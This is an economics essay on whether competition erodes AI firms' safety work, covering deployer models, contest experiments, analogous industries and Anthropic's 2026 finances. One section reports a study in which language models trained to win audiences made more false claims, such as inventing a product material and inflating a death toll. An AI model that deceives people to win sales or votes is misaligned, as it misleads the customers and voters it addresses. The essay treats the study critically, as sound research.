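K = (s × b × A / c)^(1/(1+s))

Here b is the accident cost per unit of output that safety work could remove, and s is how quickly that cost falls as safety work increases. A is how much profit the firm loses when its unit costs rise, and c is the price of a unit of safety work. With K units of safety work, the firm loses A × b/Kˢ in profit to accidents and pays c × K for the work. The formula follows from the firm adding safety work until one more unit would save exactly what it costs. If s is 1, K is the square root of bA/c, so b must quadruple before the firm doubles its safety work.

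Competition enters the model through A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it earns more on each sale and also takes customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain when customers switch between firms. When three deployers sell moderately similar products and s equals 1, each aims for 29 percent more safety work than would maximize the industry's profit.

In the same example, though, the deployers still aim for about 9 percent less than would be best for firms and customers together, and that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Deployers invest more than this benchmark requires only when products are very similar or there are many competitors.

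### Why more competitors can mean less safety work

As the number of deployers grows, each sells less, so the same safety work saves it less in accident costs. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to one set of assumptions. In this example, the provider can do safety work for a tenth of what it costs a deployer, but that work transfers imperfectly to each deployer's product, and the provider captures half of the resulting savings through a flat fee. The scale is arbitrary, with the total for two deployers set at 10.

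| Deployers | Provider's contribution | Each deployer's own work | Total behind each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 |

As the number of deployers grows, the total amount of work falls at first and then recovers. A provider's work improves every deployer's product at once, so it becomes more profitable with more deployers, and eventually the provider does all the work.

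The initial fall in Tsoy's model occurs because deployers choose less safety work as the return on it shrinks. Tsoy's explanation, that competition lowers deployers' profits and so inhibits their ability to invest, suggests the budget route, but every deployer in the model could afford more safety work. The incentive route doesn't fit either, because safety work in the model never slows a firm down or loses it customers.

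The provider may also invest too little. With two deployers, it contributes 5, but industry profit would be highest if the provider contributed 10 and the deployers contributed nothing. The total is 10 either way, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive without changing how much there is. With five deployers, the provider contributes 9.5, slightly more than the 9.0 that would maximize industry profit. This is because deployers will pay extra to keep up with each other, and some of that money reaches the provider.

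### Minimum standards and liability for the provider

The effect of a minimum standard depends on whom it binds. If a regulator requires a provider with two deployers to raise its contribution from 5 to 8, each deployer cuts its own work from 5 to 2, so the provider's work and each deployer's still add up to 10. The standard moves work to the party that can do it more cheaply, but it makes the product safer only if the required contribution exceeds 10.

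Now suppose the regulator sets a standard of 12 for the finished product. With two deployers, the provider still contributes 5 and each deployer must add 7. With five deployers, the provider supplies all 12. In Tsoy's model, neither kind of standard ever lowers total safety, but both can reduce profits. If a standard is too strict, deployers may stop using the provider's AI or the provider may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

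Moving existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges deployers for the risk it takes on. New liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. If it added 10 percent to the accident costs that safety work can remove and cut the margin on each sale by 25 percent, deployers with s equal to 1 would do about 9 percent less safety work.

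Tsoy's model also gives a reason for caution about open-weight models. Deployers that use these models get no continuing safety work from a provider, so they must do it all themselves. In the example with ten deployers, total safety work would fall from 10.4 to 6.7. Support for open models could slow a race to launch, as Choi and colleagues hope, but it could also leave each product with less safety work behind it.

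The model leaves out catastrophic risk because it assumes that the probability of accidents falls smoothly as developers add safety data. Such data may not exist for a disaster that has never happened, and the damage could far exceed what a deployer could pay.

### Three mistakes by one agent

The disagreement between the three models is smaller than it looks, because they describe different mistakes. One invoice agent could make all of them.

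If a company's invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the company loses its own money and will probably notice when it next reconciles its accounts. Tsoy's reasoning applies here, so competition gives the company good reason to prevent such errors. If the agent leaks suppliers' bank details, the suppliers suffer, and they may never trace the leak. The company then gains by not checking, as Catalini and colleagues argue. A seller of invoice agents may also skip tests if launching a month early would let it lock in customers, as in Choi and colleagues' model. A firm under competitive pressure could easily check for double payments more than its industry would like and hardly check for leaks at all, which a single figure for its safety budget would not show.

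Concern for its reputation makes a firm more careful only if customers eventually learn about its accidents. If customers can judge safety before they buy, the firm can also charge for it. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with tamper-proof records of which model produced it and who approved it.

Visible safety might also slow a race. Choi and colleagues note that part of a first mover's advantage may be a premium for having proved safe in use. A trusted certificate could let the later firm prove that it is safe too. If that cut the first mover's share from 75 to 55 percent, the gain from going first in the example with perfect tests would drop from 18 to 3.6, and both firms would test.

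None of the three models includes a firm that wants to check its agents but can't afford to. The models explain why deployers may choose to check too little, but they don't cover whether competition leaves deployers without the money to check.

### What is known about deployers' checks

Early adoption suggests that it matters how easy an AI's work is to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. It takes longer to check the work of agents that spend hours on a task.

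People also find it hard to know what needs checking. In field experiments that Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023, consultants couldn't reliably tell which tasks the AI did well, and they trusted it where they shouldn't have. Managers may not even know that there is AI work to check. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, described in 2024 how employees use it to produce more and hide this from their employers. Both findings come from people using AI as an assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that supervise agents.

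Bearing the loss doesn't guarantee that a firm will check well either. Zillow, an American property company, bought homes at prices set with the help of an algorithm. Its home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after the algorithm had systematically overvalued the homes. Zillow owned them, so it had a strong reason to get the prices right, but the errors built up on its balance sheet before they became obvious. This fits Catalini and colleagues' emphasis on slow feedback better than their emphasis on harm to others.

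Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check only samples of agents' work as agents do more of it. If a company checks every invoice and its agents then handle ten times as many, clerks who check the same number as before will check one in ten. That could be sensible if the agents have become more accurate or the clerks pick out the riskiest payments. To find out whether competition caused a decline in checking, a researcher would need to compare the share of work that firms review, and the error rate in the work they don't review, before and after a rival cuts its price.

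## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The models so far assume that every firm works out its best choice. Economists have tested this assumption since the late 1980s by paying people to compete in small contests, and most people spend more than the theory predicts. If firms do the same, a race leaves them with less money for safety than the earlier calculations suggest. In newer experiments, researchers reward AI models for winning customers or votes, then measure how truthful the models remain.

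### Contests played for money

The usual experiment is a raffle with r = 1. The researcher puts a few people, typically students, into a group, gives each some money and announces a prize. Each person decides how much to spend on a chance of winning and keeps the rest. They often play 20 or 30 rounds, against the same opponents or new ones.

Millner and Pratt ran the first of these experiments in 1989, with pairs of people competing for $8. In equilibrium each would have spent $2, but on average they spent $2.24, or 12 percent more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) covers 30 studies, and in 28 of them people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent.

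Contestants can spend more than the equilibrium amount without spending more than the prize is worth. The table below, calculated from Sheremeta's figures, covers all 39 versions of the contest, as some studies ran several.

| Players | Share of prize spent in theory | Median share actually spent | Versions in which spending exceeded the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 3 of 18 |
| 3 | 67% | 111% | 3 of 5 |
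| 4 | 75% | 143% | 11 of 13 |
| 5 to 10 | 80–90% | 285% | 3 of 3 |

With two players, spending rarely exceeded the prize, and never by more than 3 percent. With four, it nearly always did. (The last row is weak evidence, because in two of its three versions people played only once, for $5.)

If the three invoice firms each overspent by 72 percent, they would together spend $103 million competing for their $90 million prize. Each would lose more than $4 million on average, instead of keeping $10 million.

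Contest theory does better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that total spending increases with the value of the prize and the number of players, and decreases when luck matters more, all as the theory predicts. So we can trust the earlier models more to compare two kinds of race than to estimate how much of the prize is left after spending.

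People don't overspend in every kind of contest. In a *rank-order tournament*, the highest output wins, but output depends partly on luck, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In experiments with these tournaments, people on average choose about as much effort as theory predicts. AI research has some of the same features, since a laboratory can't be sure what a training run will produce and doubling a research team rarely doubles its progress. The raffle experiments may therefore exaggerate how much AI firms would overspend.

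### Why people overspend

Some of this overspending is probably error. In one experiment, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. People who received 60 to spend spent 29.3 on average, while those who received 40 spent 21.0. Choosing at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20, respectively, so these players did not do much better than if they had guessed.

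Across the 30 studies, too, people overspent more when they had more money relative to the prize. A comment published under the same title, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2017), applies a different statistical model to the same data and finds evidence that overspending rises and then falls as people receive more. It may fall because a given prize matters less to people who already have plenty. So it is hard to say whether a large increase in investment would make AI firms more wasteful.

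A company has analysts to work out how much to spend, but mistakes in a raffle cost little and are hard to notice. If one invoice firm spent 40 while its two rivals spent 20 each, its expected profit would be 5, compared with 10 if it had spent the best amount. After a single race, it would know only whether it had won.

People may also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked players how much they would spend to win a prize of zero. More than 40 percent spent something, and these players had tended to spend more when the prize was 120. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

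Other players care about beating their rivals. Mago and colleagues estimated in 2012 that 67 percent of the people in their experiment were status-seekers, who would give up some earnings to finish further ahead of the others. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity in their model of the race to build AI. If the founders of AI firms feel the same way about each other, they could overspend without making a mistake.

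### Experience, communication and unequal ability

People overspend less with experience, but after 20 or 30 rounds they usually still spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta cites a 60-round experiment in which players who could see more about how the contest was going overspent less in the long run. But people who have just won tend to spend more in the next round, like gamblers who believe in a lucky streak. AI firms get far fewer rounds to learn from because major releases come only every few months, and the technology changes between them.

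People also overspend less when they decide together. Pairs who chose a joint amount spent 25 percent less than individuals. A board of directors might restrain a founder in the same way. However, when each member of a competing team decides alone how much to contribute, teams overspend even more than individuals do, according to Sheremeta's 2018 review.

The rule for dividing the prize affects how much people spend, which theory doesn't predict. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a prize for a single winner with a prize shared in proportion to spending, and people who shared the prize spent amounts closer to the equilibrium. They could see what each extra unit of spending earned them, and no one won outright. This is a modest reason to expect less waste in an AI market where several firms prosper.

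Communication has the largest effect. When two rivals can talk before they choose, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people often tossed a coin to decide the winner, even when the loser was free to ignore the result. These players agreed only to save money. Two AI firms that reached such an agreement could spend the savings on testing, but they could also pay them out to shareholders.

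Total spending falls as the gap between players widens, as the all-pay auction and the raffle both predict, and weaker players cut back against stronger ones. People also spend less in a best-of-three contest once one of them is ahead. These laboratory results support the earlier conclusion that firms spend more when a slower rival catches up.

Level rivals do have one advantage, in that they find it easier to cooperate. In a patent-race experiment published in 2005, Silipo gave pairs of players the chance to cooperate. Many did, but mostly when neither had a head start.

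The experiments give less support to Hinnosaar's conclusion that a firm can discourage its rivals by spending early and visibly. According to Sheremeta's 2018 review, the first mover gains an advantage in some experiments but not in others, because second movers often try to equalize the chances of winning instead of maximizing their own earnings. If AI firms respond this way, announcing a huge data centre will mostly provoke matching announcements.

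### From a few dollars to a company's budget

A student who overspends in a laboratory experiment loses a few dollars, which the experimenter usually provided. People who earned their money in an earlier task spend less. A company that overspends by 72 percent every year will run out of money unless investors keep replacing it, so bankruptcy should remove some of the worst overspenders from the market. AI firms have such investors and may be able to overspend for longer than most companies.

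The players in these contests also decide only how much to spend on trying to win. They keep whatever they don't spend, and nobody is hurt if they win carelessly. We can learn from these contests how much of a prize's value competitors might spend in a race, but not whether the losers would then skimp on safety.

An experimenter could test that by adding a second stage, in which players pay for checks that protect bystanders from an accident. Players who had lost money in the contest might buy fewer checks because they were poorer, or because competing had made them more selfish. To separate these causes, the experimenter could take the same amount of money from randomly chosen people who had not competed. If they also bought fewer checks, a shortage of money would be part of the cause, as the budget route predicts. To test the incentive route, the experimenter could make each check lower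 a player's chance of winning and see how many checks the players give up.

### AI models trained to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities.

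In the simpler of two training methods, a model wrote two versions of each message, the audience chose between them, and the model learned to write more like the winner. In the other, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare new messages with the original product description, biography or article and look for false claims and other harms.

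The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 percent of its contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
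| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that used populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent, and both models' posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

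El and Zou describe the harms as relative increases, which sound much larger than absolute ones. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from the same model trained in different ways. The training method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, and the method that raised deceptive marketing by 14 percent increased sales by 5.9 percent.

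Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles. If a model wrote one message for each, Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. El and Zou repeated the check three times and got similar results, which rules out inconsistency in the checker but not luck in which messages the models wrote.

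El and Zou tested one case with real people, and the gains carried over. Readers saw pairs of sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The readers may have liked the livelier style, since fewer than 3 percent of the trained model's pitches contained a false claim.

It is less clear that the models became less truthful *because* false claims win. Qwen barely improved at sales under either method but made more false claims under both. Llama won more contests on social media while making fewer false claims. Any further training might make a small model a little less accurate, whatever the training rewards. One could test this by training the same models on randomly chosen messages and seeing whether false claims rise as much.

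The experiment also doesn't vary the amount of competition. In training, each model competes only with another draft of its own, and no rival improves in response. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its sales agent the same way. To find out whether competition makes things worse, a researcher would have to vary the number of rivals or how quickly they catch up, and see whether firms then choose to train their agents harder for sales.

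In the simulated market, the seller faces no penalty for a false claim, because customers never receive the product and so can't return it, complain or shop elsewhere next time. A real shop would face refunds and bad reviews if a case it sold as silicone turned out not to be, and Tsoy's model suggests that competition would then give the shop more reason to prevent the error. The experiment is a better guide to harms that fall on other people, such as political disinformation, where a campaign may gain votes from a lie without facing any penalty.

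No one in the experiment runs short of money, either. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts, so a firm that relied on such an instruction would have to check its agent again after each round of training. But having another AI model read roughly a thousand short messages is cheap for almost any company. If a firm released an agent like this without checking it, haste or indifference would be a likelier reason than a lack of money for safety.

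## What other industries show

The experiments involved small sums, simulated customers or both. Companies in older industries have competed with real money for decades, and some of their records are detailed enough to test each step of the argument separately. Stock traders have competed to be fastest, airlines and banks have been through good and bad financial years, and private garages compete for car inspection business.

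### Racing for millionths of a second

When the price of a future on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, everything that tracks the index can briefly still be bought elsewhere at the old price. The first trader to react can buy at the old price and sell at the new one, which economists call *latency arbitrage*. Meanwhile, the dealers who posted the old prices rush to cancel them. All the fast traders see the same public news, so they compete only on speed, and the race is close to an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay their bids.

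*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) followed one of these trades, between the Chicago future and a fund that holds the same shares, from 2005 to 2011. Over that period, the time a typical opportunity lasted before somebody took it fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7. The profit from each opportunity hardly changed, and the number of opportunities depended on how much prices moved, not on how fast traders were, so the total profit available did not shrink as traders got faster. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

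Getting faster at trading was expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable, built in 2010 for $300 million, that shortened the round trip between Chicago and New York by about three thousandths of a second. Microwave links were soon faster. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms keep joining the race until together they spend the whole prize on speed. Ordinary investors pay for this, because dealers who expect to lose some races charge a little more on every trade.

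Nobody could measure the races directly at the time, because ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used data that Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data included every message between traders and the exchange, even for failed orders, and came to 2.2 billion messages covering the shares of the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two traders went for the same price at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

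A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's but won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up 22 percent of trading in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses, so they were mostly racing each other and the dealers.

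The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later. At 537 races a day, that comes to roughly £1,000 per stock per day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They calculate that investors' trading costs would fall by 17 percent if the races stopped.

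The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. More seriously for our purposes, Aquilina and colleagues measured the size of the prize but not what firms spent to win it, so we don't know the dissipation ratio. They cite a study of Swedish data in which faster firms earned significantly more than slower ones, which suggests some firms kept part of the prize even as the whole industry sped up.

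Speed has also been useful. Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human trading with electronic trading made it much cheaper, though most of the savings seem to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. AI could follow a similar pattern, since customers gain a lot from getting a much better agent a year earlier but very little from getting it a week before a rival releases one.

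The race may also have made markets less stable, which is a hazard for everyone who trades in them. Budish and colleagues told the American futures regulator that continuous trading assumes infinitely fast computers, and that this causes instability because real computers can fall behind. Investigators thought message backlogs played a part when American government bond prices swung wildly within minutes in October 2014. But none of these researchers looked at whether trading firms tested their software less to keep up, so the evidence covers a race's effect on the prize but not on safety budgets.

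### Taking away the reward for being first

Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and matches them at a single price.

Suppose a dealer offers a share at £10.00 and news arrives that makes it worth £10.05. On a continuous market, the first buyer to reach the exchange gains 5p. In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to cancel the offer before the batch closes. If the dealer doesn't cancel in time, fast traders bid against each other and push the price close to £10.05, so most of the gain goes back to the dealer. A trader who is ten millionths of a second faster than the rest benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second before the auction, which is a chance of one in 10,000. Firms therefore have almost no reason to buy faster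 equipment, though they may still do so.

Exchanges have mostly tried a milder measure, the *speed bump*, which delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second. If a bump delays everyone equally, orders arrive in the same sequence as before and traders still race to be first. It helps only if some actions are exempt from the delay. The American exchange IEX holds orders back by 350 millionths of a second but updates the prices of some resting orders itself without delay, so fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices. Other designs delay only the traders who want to take a posted price, which gives dealers time to withdraw it. American regulators approved IEX in 2016 but rejected a proposal of the second kind from another exchange, Cboe's EDGA, in 2020.

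In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second and exempted some dealers' orders from it. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that dealers on Alpha used the delay to withdraw their quotes when they saw a large order reach other exchanges, and that trading became more expensive across the whole market. A delay at one exchange can therefore shift the costs of the race onto the others. A common release window for AI models would work on the same principle as the batch auction, and it would face the same problem if some developers did not take part.

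### Airlines after a bad year

Airlines offer a better test of whether profits pay for safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rate of each of 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself lower profits in the year it happens. Rose also adjusted for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all carriers in a given year.

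When an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The difference is about the same as one year of general progress in air safety, since accident rates in the sample were also falling by about 7 percent a year for other reasons, such as better aircraft.

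Chance alone would produce an estimate that large about 7 percent of the time. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the effect was larger and more certain. This makes it unlikely that the link exists just because some airlines have managers who are better at both profit and safety.

The effect seems to come mainly from the smaller carriers. Rose estimated that the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents among them, but found no clear effect among the largest carriers. Accidents are too rare to prove that the groups differ, so Rose also looked at *incidents*, dangerous events that stop short of an accident, for 26 carriers from 1981 to 1986. The groups differed clearly on this measure. A rise of one percentage point in margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small carriers, but slightly more at large ones.

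The budget route predicts this pattern, but Rose had no data on what airlines spent on maintenance or training. The same pattern would appear if airlines close to bankruptcy took more risks because their owners had little left to lose, even if the airlines could still afford every repair. Rose lists both explanations and says the data can't separate them.

Rose also suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, may hold large airlines more tightly to its rules. If so, more of their safety spending was required, and they had less room to cut it in a bad year. The other possibility is that large airlines could borrow more easily. The biggest AI developers can raise money but don't face anything like the FAA, so the pattern among large airlines is more likely to hold for them if easier borrowing explains it.

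The airline evidence shows little about competition itself. The United States let airlines choose their own fares and routes from 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Deregulation could have reduced safety only if it substantially reduced profits, and Rose did not estimate its effect on them.

A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University looked at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. Even so, a small saving can get a firm to its goal when it is just short, but not when it is far below. If AI firms behave the same way, the risk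 is greatest when a developer is close to a target it has promised investors, and a poor developer may be no more dangerous than a rich one.

### Banks with less to lose

For banks, economists have tested the effect of competition as well as profits. Their central idea is *franchise value* (or charter value), which is what a bank's expected future profits are worth today. Owners lose those profits if the bank fails, so a bank with a high franchise value should be careful. Competition lowers franchise value, which should make banks less careful.

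Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, put this into a model. A bank can make safe loans or gamble on risky ones. If the gamble pays off, the bank keeps the winnings, and if it fails, the regulator closes the bank and somebody else covers much of the loss. The bank stays careful as long as

extra profit from gambling now ≤ chance of failure × value today of the future profits it would lose

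Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from safe loans, and its future profits are worth $10 million today. By gambling, it could earn an extra $0.8 million this year on average, with a 10 percent chance of failure. That chance costs it $1 million in expected future profits, so it stays with safe loans. Now competition forces it to pay depositors more, and its yearly profit halves. Its future is worth only $5 million, and a 10 percent chance of losing that costs $0.5 million. The extra profit from gambling has meanwhile risen slightly to $0.85 million, because a bank that fails doesn't pay depositors the higher rate. The bank gambles. (These numbers are invented.)

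The bank in this example always has enough money to check its loans, and its profits make it careful only because it could lose them. This is a third way for competition to lower safety, separate from the incentive and budget routes, and it needs different remedies. Better prospects would make the bank more careful, but a grant that it keeps whatever happens would not.

Regulators usually respond by making a bank's owners put in more of their own money, which they lose if the bank fails. Hellmann and colleagues show that this deters gambling less than one might hope. Suppose the regulator requires another $5 million from the owners of the weaker bank. That adds about $0.5 million to the expected cost of gambling. But if this money costs the bank $0.2 million a year more than it earns, the value of the bank's future falls from $5 million to $3 million, which cancels $0.2 million of that increase.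 The gamble now costs the bank $0.8 million on average, still less than it gains. Hellmann and colleagues would combine such requirements with a ceiling on the interest that banks may pay depositors, so that banks can't compete away their profits. Savers would then earn less interest.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the idea on American banks. Deposit insurance had worked well for decades before serious trouble began in the early 1980s, and Keeley argued that growing competition had caused the trouble by eroding banks' franchise values. The study covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with higher franchise value held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders thought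 them safer. But a bank's market value also falls when investors learn that its loans are bad, so low franchise value, measured this way, may be a symptom of risk as well as a cause.

*Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) found that between 1986 and 2003, franchise value restrained banks clearly at first but less clearly towards the end, although it had risen on average. Furlong and Kwan think this is because banks by then held more capital and faced stricter supervision, which also limited their risk-taking. As with the large airlines, profits seem to matter less once rules force firms to be careful. But the data stop well before the 2008 crisis, so we can't conclude that the rules of 2003 were strict enough.

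Other economists think competition may instead make banks safer. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also showed that the theory's prediction can easily reverse once borrowers are included. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans. Its borrowers then keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they choose riskier projects and default more often. In that case, competition makes banks safer by making loans cheaper. Zigraiova and Havranek pooled the published estimates in 2016 and found hardly any relationship on average between competition and stability. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020) later replicated their analysis in *Another Look at ‘Bank Competition and Financial Stability’*.

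An average near zero could mean that competition has no effect, or that several effects cancel out. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes how effects might cancel out. In its model, banks with thin margins may choose safer loans because they know they are close to failure. They still fail more often, because thin margins leave them less able to absorb losses, and they may also build up smaller reserves. A researcher who looked only at the loans would conclude that competition had made these banks safer. An AI firm in the same position might test its agents very carefully and still have no money left to pay for a recall.

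### Inspectors who compete for customers

In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet pollution limits. The state licenses the garages and fixes the price of a test, so they can't compete by charging less. Most of them also repair cars, and a driver who passes the test may come back for years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages to find out whether garages with more competitors are more lenient.

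Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars at inspection, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional rival, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. New garages, which had few customers and poor chances of survival, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to go elsewhere responded less to competition.

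A higher pass rate doesn't prove that a garage cheated, since its customers may have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues addressed this by comparing two kinds of test. For cars built before 1996, the garage measures exhaust at the tailpipe, and a mechanic can temporarily tamper with the car or test a different one in its place. From 2004, newer cars had a test that reads the car's own computer. Competition raised leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and cleaner cars would not easily explain that difference.

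Cheating was common. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed, and a covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10 percent of garages testing one car in place of another. These figures include cheating for any reason, so they don't measure how much competition adds.

Bennett and colleagues describe similar results in other industries. When a third large agency began to rate bonds, ratings went up. Liver-transplant centres that faced competition put patients into intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Rival centres did the same, so patients ended up in about the same order as if every centre had been honest. Similarly, the three invoice firms all shipped early and none gained from it.

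An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is like the New York driver, because it wants to pass. More audit firms would then give it more chances to find a lenient one. The comparison is limited because the price of the New York test was fixed, and Bennett and colleagues expect cheating to be most attractive when a new firm can't win customers with a low price. AI auditors can compete on price, though they might do it by checking less. The comparison also fails if the developer's customers insist on an auditor with a reputation for strictness. The difference between the tailpipe and computer tests suggests another remedy, making results harder to manipulate. This would probably work better than giving auditors more money, because nothing in the New York data suggests that garages passed dirty cars because they couldn't afford to test them properly.

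### How closely AI resembles these industries

| | Do customers notice failures? | Do rules set a minimum? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trading | Hardly: races cost about 5p on a £1,000 trade | Not for speed | Dealers, who pass it on to investors |
| Airlines | Crashes yes, poor maintenance no | Yes, with inspections | Passengers, the airline and its insurers |
| Banks | Rarely before the bank fails | Yes, on capital and risk | Owners at first, then depositors or the state |
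| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want to pass | Yes, but inspectors evade it | People who breathe the air |
| AI agents | Depends on the mistake | Only in part | Depends on the mistake |

Of these industries, airlines have the strongest reasons to be careful. A crash makes the news, the FAA sets minimum safety standards, and the airline suffers along with its passengers. Profits still seem to have affected safety at smaller airlines. The effect might be stronger in AI, where all three protections are weaker. But we can't apply Rose's figures to AI firms. A typical swing in an airline's margin was under 8 percentage points, while an AI firm that spends far more than it earns from sales may have a margin of minus 100 percent and plenty of cash from investors.

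The best comparison for the invoice agent depends on the mistake. A company whose agent pays a supplier twice is in Zillow's position, while one whose agent leaks the supplier's bank details is closer to the New York garage. A disaster that hit everyone would be like a much larger bank failure, since the firm can lose no more than it owns. Franchise value then gives the most profitable developers the most reason to be careful, unless they think a rival is about to take their future profits anyway.

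Researchers will struggle to repeat Rose's test on AI firms. Rose needed 30 years of records and hundreds of accidents to detect a difference of 7 percent, and serious AI accidents are too few and too varied for that. Counts of lesser incidents would be easier to collect, but they depend on how much each firm reports. Rose warns that careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones, which could be why the large, profitable carriers appeared to have more. An AI firm may likewise publish more failures because it looks harder for them.

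## What AI firms' accounts and decisions show

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed an S-1, the document American companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. It amended the filing on November 2 to add its results for July to September. Outsiders had mostly relied on leaks to judge a leading AI developer's finances, and they can now see roughly how much of its revenue Anthropic spends on competing. The filing discloses very little about safety spending, so the evidence on that comes mainly from pledges, policies and staff testimony.

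### Where Anthropic's revenue goes

The table's figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable donations. Some first-quarter figures are the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
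|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames its latest loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

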